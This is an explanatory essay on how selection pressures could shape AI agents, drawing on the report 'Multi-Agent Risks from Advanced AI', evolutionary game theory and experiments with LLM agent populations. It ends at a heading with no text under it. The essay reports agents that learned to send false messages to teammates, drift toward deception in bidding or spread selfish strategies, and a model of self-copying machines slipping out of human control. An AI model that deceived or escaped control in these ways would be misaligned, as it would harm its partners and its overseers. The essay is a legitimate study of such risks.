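# Selection pressures as a risk factor in the report "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI"

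## What the report claims about selection

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Lewis Hammond, Alan Chan and colleagues, is a technical report on the dangers that arise when many AI systems interact. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation among AI systems and people, published it in February 2025. Its more than forty authors come from universities, AI companies and research institutes. The report mainly covers AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with some autonomy, and it leaves out risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single system. It sorts the remaining risks into three failure modes. Miscoordination occurs when agents that share a goal fail to cooperate, conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate, and collusion occurs when agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as in a market.

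The authors then describe seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. Besides selection pressures, these are information that some agents have and others lack, network effects, feedback between adapting agents that destabilises a system, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency (goals or abilities that appear only at the level of a group), and security weaknesses specific to groups of agents. The factors can overlap, and the authors do not present the list as complete. According to a note on the title page, authorship does not imply endorsement of every claim, given the number of authors.

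Selection pressures matter mostly for conflict, much of which takes the form of a social dilemma, where each agent gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Hammond and colleagues give a low-stakes example. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later, and cancel the other bookings. This gives a single user a wide choice, but if every user has such an assistant, the restaurants look full and hardly anyone can book. How agents behave in these dilemmas depends partly on the traits they have acquired, and the section on selection pressures is about where those traits come from.

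### Evolution and selection pressure

The idea of selection comes from biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* gives one of Charles Darwin's examples, in which some wolves have longer legs than others. The faster wolves catch more prey and leave more offspring, which inherit the long legs, so after enough generations the trait spreads through the population. In 1970, the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced this argument to three conditions: individuals vary, the variation affects how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring resemble their parents in this respect. Fitness is how well a trait or an individual survives and leaves copies of itself.

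Nothing in these conditions mentions genes, so anything that varies and leaves copies might meet them. Philosophers dispute how far the theory stretches beyond living things, and some have described populations that meet Lewontin's conditions without evolving, for instance because selection holds several variants in balance. The basic arithmetic is simple, though, for things that copy whole, as software does. Suppose a share p of agents has trait A, with fitness w_A, and the rest have fitness w_B. In the next round the share with trait A is

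p′ = p·w_A / (p·w_A + (1 − p)·w_B).

A trait that starts in 10% of the agents and gives them a constant 20% advantage reaches about 41% of agents after ten rounds of selection and 81% after twenty. A modest advantage is enough to make a trait widespread if it lasts for many rounds.

Hammond and colleagues define selection pressures as forces that shape the evolution of biological or artificial systems and so determine which characteristics thrive and which disappear. In a footnote, they distinguish these from competitive pressures, which can exist even when nothing can adapt. For example, two trading programs with fixed rules can compete for the same profits without either one changing. Selection begins when somebody retunes the losing program or replaces it with a copy of the winner. Selection can also occur without competition, since a training process can shape a single agent.

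### How selection reaches AI agents

Hammond and colleagues identify gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, as the most salient selection pressure today. A developer chooses a training objective, a numerical measure of the model's performance, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to improve the score. This makes behaviour that raises the score more likely and behaviour that lowers it less likely. Hammond and colleagues compare this process to the development of a single organism rather than the evolution of a species. That comparison is slightly at odds with calling gradient descent a selection pressure, because it needs no population of competing variants. It is a selection pressure only in the broad sense that it preserves some traits and discards others.

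Selection after release is closer to Darwin's process, because developers and users keep the agents that perform well and replace the others. Hammond and colleagues draw here on *Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), which proposes studying machines much as biologists study animals. According to that paper, developers copy successful behaviours, and the success of the institutions that build or use AI ultimately drives the process. Its most obvious example is automated trading, where a profitable strategy spreads when its developers move to another company or when rivals reverse-engineer it. The result need not be what the public would want. A social media site that does not optimise for engagement may go out of business, even if the sites that replace it make political polarisation worse.

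Some developers imitate evolution by keeping a population of candidate agents, scoring them all, and building the next population from altered copies of the best. Selection can also act on what agents pass to one another, even while their parameters stay the same. For example, a developer or another agent can copy a strategy that worked, or a prompt, which is the set of written instructions that a language model agent follows. This is a form of cultural evolution, which *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) defines as change in cultural information over time through variation, transmission and selection. The paper includes human preferences among the forces of selection. When developers train a model on human feedback, the model produces several solutions and people pick the most suitable.

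Hammond and colleagues give several reasons why AI agents may change faster than organisms. Natural selection is slow, and genetic differences between generations are small. Even human culture spreads only as fast as people can learn from each other. But developers can update an agent's parameters efficiently and rewrite or recombine its software almost at will, and agents can transmit vast amounts of information quickly. A language model can even change its behaviour within a single conversation by learning from the examples in it. Rahwan and colleagues describe an extreme case where one improvement in one driverless car reaches millions of others through a software update. They also say that constraints such as software patents and privacy law can slow this process.

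Speed by itself favours no particular trait. Rapid selection would make a cooperative tendency dominant as quickly as an aggressive one, though it would leave people less time to notice a harmful change. Hammond and colleagues point out that speed also helps researchers, who can test their models of selection more quickly on software than on animals.

### Harmful dispositions

The traits are either capabilities or dispositions. A capability is something an agent can do. A disposition is a lasting tendency in how it pursues its goals, such as honesty or vengefulness, and can be largely independent of those goals. For example, two agents told to sell a house for the best price may both be able to invent a rival bidder, while only one tends to do it. The two kinds of trait are connected, since an agent might become more deceptive only after it has learned to deceive reliably. Hammond and colleagues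 acknowledge the danger of anthropomorphism but argue that talk of character traits is becoming more meaningful as agents interact in more open-ended and human-like ways. They add that vague or high-level instructions leave more room for such traits to show.

On selection, "Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI" focuses mainly on dispositions that arise from competition. The report considers it "plausible" that evolution selected for conflict-prone dispositions in humans, such as vengefulness, aggression, selfishness, deception and spitefulness towards out-groups. It says selection "could" also favour such traits in machine-learning systems if developers train them in more competitive multi-agent settings. This might happen where developers judge systems by their performance relative to rivals, or where the agents' objectives are fundamentally opposed.

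Both steps are tentative. The claim about humans is a hypothesis about the distant past, and its extension to machines rests on analogy and on theoretical work that the report cites but does not develop. The accompanying case study found that cooperation varied widely between populations of different language models. *Evolving Deception* (2026) later reported an experiment in which agents that revise their own strategies drift towards deception in competitive bidding.

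Harmful dispositions may also come from human data, even without competition between agents. Language models learn from human writing and feedback, and they pick up human biases. One that matters for conflict is the fixed-pie error, the mistaken belief that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A buyer who cares mostly about the delivery date and a seller who cares mostly about the price could both gain if the buyer accepted a higher price for a better date, but a negotiator who makes this error does not look for that trade. People also tend to judge fairness in their own favour, so each side may reject an offer that the other sincerely considers generous. Vengefulness is another example, and it can worsen a conflict that both sides would do better to end.

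Hammond and colleagues note that willingness to punish defectors, those who exploit the cooperation of others, is critical to sustaining cooperation in many contexts. They regard vengefulness as a crude way to do this and would prefer punishments that avoid needless losses. They also accept that some human patterns of thought reduce the risk of conflict, so human data do not push agents uniformly towards harm. In Darwinian terms, the data supply part of the variation. An agent may acquire a vengeful tendency from its training text before any competition begins, and selection then affects whether that tendency spreads.

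### Capabilities from mutual adaptation

Hammond and colleagues also worry about undesirable capabilities. When agents learn against one another, each exploits the other's weaknesses and has to repair its own, so both become more capable. Researchers call this an autocurriculum, because the agents in effect set each other increasingly hard tasks. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, owed much of its strength to games against itself. Hammond and colleagues fear that the same process could run unchecked among agents in the wider world and give them growing abilities for ends that nobody understands. As evidence, they cite two earlier studies, both with agents far simpler than today's language models.

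In the better known of them, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) had two teams play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker saw any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on using the objects, but the agents still went through six phases of strategy and counter-strategy. Hiders learned to build shelters out of boxes, seekers learned to get over the walls with ramps, and hiders responded by putting the ramps out of reach. Seekers later learned to ride on top of a box to reach a shelter, and hiders then learned to lock the boxes as well.

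OpenAI's own account of the work, *emergent tool use*, acknowledges that the researchers had not known their environment supported some of these strategies. Two of its findings limit the lesson. Agents that trained on smaller batches of experience never learned the defence against ramps within the number of games allowed. On new tasks, the hide-and-seek agents often did better than agents without that training, but not by much.

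The hide-and-seek teams had opposed goals from the start. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, instead studied how a single selfish agent affects a cooperative team. In one task, six agents had to visit every free cell of a grid as quickly as possible, and each earned a reward for every cell it reached first. The agents shared information through messages, and learned during training what to put in them. The researchers then replaced one agent with another that maximised only its own reward, and kept the others' behaviour fixed.

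The newcomer learned to send false messages about the cells it had covered. Its average return was 45.5 without communication and 103.7 with it, while the cooperative agents' average fell from 67.1 to 45.6. Across three tasks, communication raised the selfish agent's return by 112% to 229%. Nobody had rewarded it for lying, but false messages raised its return and it had no incentive to consider the other agents.

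The selfish agent's advantage depended on competition for resources and on whether the rest of the team could learn. In an environment where the agents did not compete for the same resources, adversarial messages made no difference to performance. When Blumenkamp and Prorok let the team resume learning, its average recovered to 60.8 and the selfish agent's return dropped to 32.9, less than it had earned without sending any messages. Hammond and colleagues cite the study in a passage on agents that adapt to one another, but the manipulation arose while only one side was adapting and stopped benefiting the selfish agent once both sides could. The experiment is good evidence that self-interest can produce deception without anyone intending it, but poor evidence that deception keeps its advantage when the victims can learn.

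### What is in dispute

Hammond and colleagues claim only that some aspects of training, and of selection by the people who deploy and use agents, can lead to undesirable behaviour. They give no probability for this. They expect agents to be more likely to learn cooperative dispositions if their training rewards cooperation. The Cooperative AI Foundation stated in *New Report*, its announcement of 19 February 2025, that most of the dynamics in the report had not yet emerged, but it did not name the exceptions.

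How serious the possibility is depends on whether competition favours harmful traits over cooperative ones, and whether people control which agents survive well enough to prevent the harmful ones from spreading. Competition may not favour harmful traits, because an aggressive or deceptive agent may also provoke retaliation, lose partners or, like the false messenger on the grid, meet opponents who learn. On human control, Rahwan and colleagues observe that algorithms, unlike animals, have a designer with an objective, and *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) makes a similar point, that human preferences shape the evolution of machine behaviour. But the designers and users who choose between agents are often rival firms and their customers, who choose for performance, and a harmful trait may sometimes improve it.

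## Why competition might favour aggression and deception

Evolutionary game theory studies how strategies spread through a population according to their success in a game, whether or not the players understand it. Hammond and colleagues draw on this theory to suggest that competition could select for conflict-prone AI agents. However, a small change in the assumptions of a game-theoretic model can turn selection for spite into selection for altruism.

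### Aggression

The standard model of aggression is the Hawk-Dove game, which grew out of 1973 work on animal conflict by the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price. Two animals compete for a prize. A hawk fights until it wins or is injured, while a dove retreats as soon as the other attacks. Suppose the prize adds 2 points and an injury subtracts 4. When two hawks meet, each is equally likely to win or be injured, so each averages −1. Two doves share the prize and get 1 each. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 2 and the dove gets 0.

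Among doves, a rare hawk earns 2 while the others earn 1, so hawks spread. Among hawks, a rare dove earns 0 while the others earn −1, so doves spread. Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because a trait's success depends on how common it is. If a share p of the population fights, a hawk earns 2 − 3p on average and a dove earns 1 − p. The two are equal when p is one half, which agrees with the general formula for two-strategy games in *How to study the evolution of parametrized games?* (Karev, 2024). At that point the average payoff is 0.5, although everyone would earn 1 if nobody fought.

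An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common, resists every rare alternative, whether or not the outcome is good for anyone. Strategy S is stable if, for each alternative T, either S earns more against S than T does, or they earn the same against S but S earns more against T than T earns against itself. Always fighting (hawk) and never fighting (dove) both fail this test, but fighting half the time passes. It earns 0.5 against itself, as hawks and doves do against it, but it earns −0.5 against a hawk, where another hawk would earn −1, and 1.5 against a dove, where another dove would earn 1.

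When the harm from an injury exceeds the value of the prize, the stable share of fighters is the prize's value divided by that harm. For a prize worth 2, reducing the harm from 4 to 2.5 raises the share from 50% to 80% and lowers the average payoff from 0.5 to 0.2. Less harmful injuries leave the population worse off because they encourage many more fights. If the harm falls below the value of the prize, everyone fights.

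This could matter for AI agents because a developer can restart an agent after a ruinous dispute, while its user may bear the loss. That loss discourages aggression only if the people choosing between agents take it into account. The game is also simplified, since its players cannot recognise one another, remember past meetings or choose whom to deal with.

### Spite and relative performance

A hawk at least fights for a prize. Spite means harming another at a cost to oneself, and selection on absolute payoffs should remove it, because the cost lowers the author's own fitness. Relative performance changes the calculation. Suppose an act costs its author c and costs one of its N − 1 rivals h. The rivals' average falls by h/(N − 1), so the author's standing against that average changes by

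h/(N − 1) − c.

With c = 1 and h = 3, the saboteur gains 2 when there are two competitors, breaks even when there are four, and loses 0.7 when there are eleven. In the largest group, most of the benefit goes to the nine rivals that were not targeted, which gave up nothing. Selection on relative performance therefore favours targeted sabotage more in a market with a few large competitors than in a crowded one.

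A crowded market gives no such protection if the act harms every rival. Their average then falls by the full 3, and the agent responsible gains 2 in standing however many rivals there are. An agent could do this by corrupting a data source that all its competitors rely on. Large numbers also do not help if the comparison is local. Karev describes a model by Morgan and Steiglitz (2003) in which selection depends on how each player does against the opponent it has just faced, so every contest resembles a market of two, even in a large population.

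Selection does not always favour spite in such a model. Karev let populations with different degrees of spite compete, where a more spiteful player subtracts a larger fraction of its opponent's payoff from its own. The underlying games were all versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a two-player social dilemma in which defecting earns a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Selection favoured no spite in one version and maximum spite in another. This is partly because the populations in both versions end up defecting, which earns each player 1 in the first and −2 in the second. Subtracting a fraction of the opponent's payoff therefore lowers a player's score in the first version and raises it in the second.

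Conflict between groups is more complicated because members can leave the fighting to others. *Evolutionarily Stable In-group Favoritism and Out-group Spite in Intergroup Conflict* (Konrad and Morath, 2011) models two groups of n players. Each player chooses how much effort to contribute, a group's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, and every member of the winning group receives a prize Q. A strategy is stable in this model if a single player who deviates from it cannot earn more than the average of the other players.

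The stable effort is Q/(4n − 2) per player, whereas players who cared only about their own payoff would contribute Q/(4n). Selection therefore produces a third more fighting in groups of two and about 11% more in groups of five. The difference shrinks towards zero as groups grow.

Loyalty to one's own side can produce the same extra effort as hostility, and Konrad and Morath prove that the two are substitutes. In groups of two, players who give their teammate's payoff a weight of 1/3 and feel no spite are as stable as players who give their teammate's payoff no weight and each enemy's payoff a weight of −1/6. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2012 version of this work in support of spitefulness towards out-groups. The 2011 version supports a weaker claim, that selection can favour more fighting, with or without spite.

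### Preferences as commitments

Spite can also pay because of its effect on others. This argument uses what economists call the indirect evolutionary approach, in which selection acts on preferences and the players then choose whatever actions satisfy them. It suits the idea of a disposition, since a preference can affect behaviour in many different situations. DiGiovanni, Macé and Clifton, in *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs*, describe an influential model that Possajennikov published in 2000. Two players choose levels of activity a₁ and a₂, and player 1 earns

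a₁(κa₂ + m − a₁),

where m is a positive constant and κ measures how one player's activity affects the other. A negative κ fits two firms whose output drives down the price for both. Each player maximises its own payoff plus α times the other's, so a positive α means altruism and a negative α means spite. The only stable value is α = κ/(2 − κ). Selection therefore favours altruism when the players' activities help each other and spite when they do harm.

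When m = 1 and κ = −1, the stable α is −1/3. Two selfish players earn 0.111 each. If one becomes spiteful, it expands its activity, and the selfish player does best to cut back. The spiteful player then earns 0.12 and the selfish one 0.09. If both are spiteful, neither cuts back and each earns only 0.094. When κ = 0.5, the stable α is +1/3, and two altruists earn 0.469 each, compared with 0.444 each for two selfish players.

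The advantage depends on opponents seeing the preference and responding to it. In a related working paper, *On Evolutionary Stability of Spiteful Preferences*, Possajennikov showed that only selfish preferences are stable when players have incomplete information. Konrad and Morath's players cannot see one another's preferences either, but in a small population an agent gains relative standing from a rival's loss even if nobody responds to its preferences.

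DiGiovanni and colleagues also added agents that commit to a fixed action and ignore the opponent's preferences, which makes them immune to intimidation. Selfish behaviour and spite could then both persist, but neither was evolutionarily stable in the strict sense. When they also gave agents a tiny penalty for working out a best response, the only stable strategy was the fixed action that two selfish players would choose.

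Spite and altruism returned when agents played several games and incurred a penalty for each separate response they learned, because a single general preference carried a smaller penalty than many special rules. In simulations with ten agents, an equal mix of moderately harmful and moderately helpful games produced altruism. But when the harmful games were severely harmful and the helpful games only slightly helpful, a population became spiteful even if only about a tenth of its games were harmful. A general-purpose AI agent that brings one disposition to many tasks is more like an agent playing several games than one playing a single game, although nobody knows how large the penalty for learning separate responses is for such agents.

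### Deception and hidden traits

If a reputation for spite makes others back down, an agent may profit from pretending to be spiteful. Deception of this kind is also frequency-dependent. Suppose a buyer stands to gain 30 from a purchase, and the seller's agent asks for 10 more, claiming to have a rival bid. Refusing loses the purchase if the claim is true and saves 10 if it is false. The buyer does better to pay as long as more than a third of such claims are true, so lying is profitable until more than two thirds of them are false. Selection can therefore support a good deal of deception without making it universal.

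Honesty can survive if lying is penalised heavily enough. A seller that had to pay a penalty of more than 10 for each invented bid would have no reason to invent one. Biologists have a related idea, the handicap, which is a signal that would do a faker more harm than good. Hammond and colleagues cite Alan Grafen's *Biological signals as handicaps* (1990) first as a source on conflict-prone traits and later on the evolution of honest signalling. They also cite Martin Nowak's 2006 work twice, first on conflict-prone traits and then on human cooperation.

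The two uses are compatible, since a theory of when honesty survives also implies when it fails. But Grafen's and Nowak's work is poor support for a general tendency towards conflict if it is about honesty and cooperation. The first list also includes McNally and Jackson's 2013 work on deception, which Hammond and colleagues do not describe.

A harmful trait can also spread without deception if the people choosing between agents cannot see it. *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence* (Ely and Szentes, 2024) models an economy in which machines make both consumer goods and new machines, and copy their own software onto every machine they make. An efficient machine makes one replacement and devotes the rest of its output to people, but a copying error might create a machine that makes slightly more than one replacement. People control the electricity supply but cannot alter the software,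 and the only safeguard is the price firms will pay for each kind of machine.

If buyers can read the software perfectly, prices can stop machines that copy themselves too much from spreading, because such machines become worthless and firms give them less electricity. But if buyers see only a noisy signal of what a machine produces, however precise, the only stable outcome is an economy in which machines make only machines and humans consume nothing. This happens because, as a deviation towards more copying gets smaller, it becomes harder to detect, and the market penalty shrinks much faster than the copying advantage. A machine that makes 1.05 copies per round is hard to tell from the others, yet its line grows more than elevenfold in 50 rounds.

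This is a strong result about hidden traits, but the machines in Ely and Szentes's model are selected for copying themselves, not for aggression or deception. They also do not compete with people, unlike the AIs in Dan Hendrycks's 2023 argument that natural selection favours AIs over humans. Hammond and colleagues cite that argument alongside an earlier version of the model. Ely and Szentes also assume that nobody inspects, recalls or repairs a machine.

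### When cooperation wins

The same theory gives conditions in which cooperation spreads. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, two cooperators might earn 2 each and two defectors 1 each, while a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 and the cooperator earns 0. Defection always earns more in a single anonymous meeting. But if each round has a 90% chance of being followed by another, a pair plays ten rounds on average. A retaliator cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two retaliators earn an average of 20 each, whereas a defector who meets a retaliator earns 3 in the first round and 1 in each later round, for an average total of 12.

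Retaliators can therefore keep defectors out whenever, with these payoffs, the chance of another round exceeds one half. It is harder for retaliators to establish themselves among defectors. A retaliator earns 9 against a defector, while two defectors earn 10 each, so retaliators spread if they start above a ninth of the population and die out if they start below it.

Reputation can sustain cooperation without repeated meetings. Suppose each pair meets once, and cooperators refuse to cooperate with anyone they know to be a defector. A defector recognised with probability r earns 3 − 2r on average, while cooperators earn 2, so cooperation survives when r is above 0.5. This gives defectors a reason to deceive. A defector that hides its record well enough to cut r from 0.6 to 0.4 raises its average payoff from 1.8 to 2.2, which is more than cooperators earn.

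Group structure helps cooperation by bringing cooperators together. If each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random member of the population otherwise, cooperators earn more than defectors when r exceeds one half, even if they start out rare. Alger and Weibull (2013) reached a more general result in *Homo Moralis* for preferences that other agents can't observe. The stable preference mixes self-interest with a concern for doing what would be best if everyone did it, and the weight on this moral concern depends on how often agents meet their own type. In *How Natural Selection Can Create Both Self- and Other-Regarding Preferences* (2013), migration between groups from one generation to the next determines whether competition produces selfish individuals or ones who care about others.

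Freedom to choose partners does not guarantee cooperation. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) shows that neither purely selfish agents nor agents who maximise the pair's joint payoff win in every game. Selfish agents can get stuck in outcomes that are bad for both partners.

Punishment can sustain cooperation too. In the model of *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026), harsher penalties for defectors increase both the stable share of reciprocators and the population's welfare. If following their more complicated rule lowers the reciprocators' payoffs, their share falls. But punishment can also stabilise many behaviours other than cooperation, a point DiGiovanni and colleagues take from Boyd and Richerson (1992). If agents also punish those who fail to punish, they can enforce almost any behaviour that is better for each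 agent than being punished. Among AI agents, that could include a norm that harms people outside the group.

### Intensity of selection

The models so far say which way selection pushes, but not how hard. Intensity of selection is how strongly differences in success affect which behaviours others copy. A common way to represent it is the Fermi rule, under which an agent compares itself with a randomly chosen peer and copies that peer with probability

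1/(1 + exp(−β × payoff gap)),

where the gap is the peer's payoff minus the agent's own and β is the intensity. At β = 0 the chance is 50% whatever the gap, so behaviours spread by luck. If the peer earns 1 more, the chance is 73% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 5. Weak selection also lets worse behaviours spread. An agent copies a peer that earns 1 less 27% of the time at β = 1, but less than 1% of the time at β = 5.

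Hammond and colleagues extend the idea of selection intensity to how quickly users adopt or abandon agents and how quickly developers replace them. A firm that switches agents after every small loss selects more intensely than one with a long contract. Researchers can measure this intensity, but the result usually applies only to the population and setting they studied.

Like speed, greater intensity does not favour harmful traits in particular. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty (2025), in *Prejudice driven spite*, simulated players who divide a sum of money, where one proposes a split and both get nothing if the other refuses. Spiteful players offered little and demanded a lot, and prejudiced players treated their own kind better than others. More intense selection made spite more common when prejudice was strong, but rarer when it was weak. Similarly, in the repeated game, strong selection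 quickly removes retaliators when they make up less than a ninth of the population, while weak selection gives them some chance of drifting past that threshold.

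## What experiments with language-model agents show

Evolutionary models show what selection could favour under stated assumptions. Since 2024, researchers have also tested selection pressures on language models, and the main evidence comes from five experiments. In three of them, a rule discards or converts unsuccessful agents and spreads the behaviour of successful ones. The other two have no population of agents to select from. In one, an agent rewrites its own instructions, and in the other, researchers train a model on the messages that an audience preferred.

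### Cooperation in the donor game

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports the experiment that Hammond and colleagues summarise in their case study. The experiment used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Twelve agents, all running the same model, started with 10 units of a resource each and played twelve rounds in random pairs. One agent in each pair, the donor, could give up any amount, and the other received double that amount. The game is a social dilemma because a donor does better in the short run by giving nothing.

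No two agents met twice, so a recipient could never repay its donor, and cooperation had to depend on reputation. Each donor saw what share of its resources the recipient had given away in the previous round, what the recipient's partner had given in the round before that, and so on for up to three rounds.

After the twelve rounds, the six richest agents survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, wrote their own strategies, and joined the survivors for the next generation. Vallinder and Hughes continued for ten generations and ran the process five times with each model. The written strategies evolved through selection by rank in final wealth.

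Cooperation grew among the Claude agents in three of the five runs. Average donations in the first generation of those runs were 50%, 53% and 54%, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation cannot grow if initial donations are below some threshold, much as retaliators die out when they are too rare, but five runs are too few to establish one. Several Gemini populations became more cooperative and then collapsed. GPT-4o populations ended up slightly poorer in all five runs. One first-generation GPT-4o agent planned to open with a donation of 20%, and one tenth-generation agent with 6%.

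Rank in wealth measures relative performance, which Hammond and colleagues name as a possible source of conflict-prone traits. Cooperation still grew in most Claude runs, probably because donors could favour generous recipients. When donors saw only one round of history, cooperation grew less among Claude agents, and the small gains among Gemini agents disappeared.

In a variant, donors could also punish recipients by spending resources to destroy twice as much of the recipient's resources. Gemini agents punished in 14% of encounters and became much poorer. Claude agents punished in only 0.06% of encounters but became richer on average. Either the threat of punishment was enough to produce this improvement, or it came from chance differences between runs.

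Hammond and colleagues' summary differs from the paper. They write that Claude populations kept cooperation at around 80–90% across generations, that GPT-4 populations started at around 70% and declined, and that Gemini populations had the lowest and most volatile rates, often below 60%. But the paper's main measure is average final resources, and GPT-4o ranks lowest on it, with Gemini second. Claude's donations in the first generation were also close to half, well below the 80–90% in the summary.

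Final resources are not proportional to the cooperation rate, because donations compound. If every donor always gave half of its resources, agents would finish with about 390 units on average. The average would be about 5,400 if every donor gave 80%, and 30,720 if every donor gave everything. These errors invalidate the case study's description of Claude as consistently cooperative, but not its broad conclusion that populations of different models can develop very differently.

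Selection may not have caused all of the change. In the best Claude run, newcomers were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, while GPT-4o newcomers were often less generous. If a model tends to make strategies more generous when it revises them, generosity will rise even if survival is random. Vallinder and Hughes raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Correlated traits in an arithmetic market

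*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral condition, in which agents vary and leave copies but success does not affect copying. Such a condition can separate selection from a bias in the copying. Each population had twenty agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, which differed only in their prompts. In each of 25 rounds, every agent solved the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers.

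Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 for each wrong answer. The other did not fine errors but charged 1 for each token of output (a word or part of a word). When an agent's balance fell below zero, it went bankrupt and the researchers replaced it with a new agent, whose prompt was a rewritten copy of a prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts had information about what the market rewarded, so no agent could plan for it.

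At first, an agent with average results lost more than 200 units a round in either market, enough to bankrupt it after five rounds. Over ten runs, average accuracy in the market with fines rose from 37% to 94%, and prompts there came to include "Double-check your calculations". In the market where tokens cost money, output fell from 309 tokens to 160, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, and one prompt read "You are a silent calculator".

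In the neutral condition, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random. Accuracy still rose from 38% to 67%, about half as large a rise as in the market with fines. The rise was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so it could be due to chance, but the rewriting step may itself favour careful prompts. The best evidence for selection is therefore the difference between conditions at the end, when accuracy in the other conditions was 94% and 10%, both significantly different from 67%.

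Nobody rewarded wrong answers in the token market. Accuracy fell because the model usually needs to write out its working to get such problems right, so prompts that saved tokens also produced errors. Biologists call these correlated traits. If selection acts directly only on trait 1, with strength β₁, the average of trait 2 changes in one generation by about

Δz₂ = G₁₂β₁,

where G₁₂ measures how far the inherited parts of the two traits vary together. In the experiment, the correlation between an agent's accuracy and its token use was 0.82 overall and 0.78 in the neutral condition, so it came from the model and not from selection.

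A harmful disposition could spread in the same way, as a by-product of something users want, such as low cost or persuasiveness. Pilgrim and colleagues did not test such a disposition, and their agents did not communicate or trade. Real customers who checked the answers would also stop paying for arithmetic that was wrong nine times out of ten, so the result is more relevant to work that customers can't easily check.

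### Selfish strategies in large groups

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) simulated 512 users who copy one another's choice of assistant. Each user picks one of three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite or GPT-5.4 Mini) and gives it either a collective or a selfish attitude. For each attitude in each game, each model wrote 512 strategies and translated them into code, which then played without further calls to the model.

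The agents played three social dilemmas, each lasting 20 rounds, and saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round. In the public goods game, each agent receives an equal share of double the total contributions, even if it gave nothing. In the collective risk game, everyone receives a benefit if at least half the group contributes. In the common resource game, agents harvest a stock that regrows if they show restraint, but one round of intensive harvesting by everyone destroys it permanently.

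After four games, each user compared its payoff with that of a random peer and copied the peer's model and attitude with a probability given by the Fermi rule. Selection was fairly weak, since even the largest possible payoff gap gave only a 73% chance of copying. Occasional random changes kept all the options available. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, across 100 runs. Welfare is 0% at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100% at the highest.

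| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Common resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

Random change alone would leave about half the users with a collective attitude, so selection favoured selfishness in five of the six cases and the collective attitude only slightly in the sixth. Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection. Some groups of four happen to consist entirely of collective users, who do so well together that others copy them, but chance almost never produces an entirely collective group of 64.

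In the public goods game, agents in larger groups also had less incentive to contribute. The game always doubles contributions and splits them equally, so an agent that gives up 1 unit gets back 0.5 in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. This accounts for some of the extra selfishness in large groups.

Welfare could also be low without selfish users. In the common resource game, a group of 64 agents using only Gemini's collective strategies reached 50% of the possible welfare. The main result held at different selection strengths, although the exact figures changed.

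The selfish attitude came from the prompt, so the experiment shows which instructions spread among users, but not whether models become selfish without such a prompt. The simulated users also cared only about payoffs and faced no obstacles to switching assistants. Real users may be loyal to a brand or object to what their assistant does, and real agents often know whom they are dealing with.

### Newer models in two-player games

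The closest follow-up to the donor game with newer models is Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), which instead used the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma to test GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Gemini models (3.1 Pro and 2.5 Flash). Each model wrote strategies with aggressive, cooperative and neutral attitudes under three styles of prompt. In populations of twelve, agents with higher payoffs were copied more often until only one attitude remained.

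The three attitudes started in equal numbers, so each would win a third of runs by chance alone. The cooperative attitude won most often in ten of the twelve combinations of model and prompt, and the neutral one did in the other two. The aggressive attitude won between 2% and 27% of runs. When 10% of moves went wrong at random, it won more often in every combination, taking between 14% and 40% of runs. A mistaken defection can set off retaliation between agents that would otherwise have kept cooperating.

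These results fit the theory better than they fit any fixed ranking of companies. In a repeated game between two players, retaliation hurts only the defector, while in a large anonymous group it hurts everyone. OpenAI's GPT-4o came last in the donor game, but its GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four models in Zúñiga Bolívar's experiment. However, GPT-5.4 Mini also wrote the selfish strategies that 65% of users ended up with in Willis and colleagues' public goods game with groups of 64.

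The early success of Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a poor guide to current models. *CoopEval* (2026) found that recent models consistently defect in social dilemmas that they play only once. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* also cites research in which models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperated less. Cooperation among newer models seems to depend on the setting, such as whether it provides repeated meetings or binding contracts. *CoopEval* also mixed different models in one population, which Vallinder and Hughes had not done. As its agents adapted towards better performers, GPT-4o, Qwen-30B and a Gemini model with reasoning switched on eventually lost out to the others.

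### Deception through self-revision

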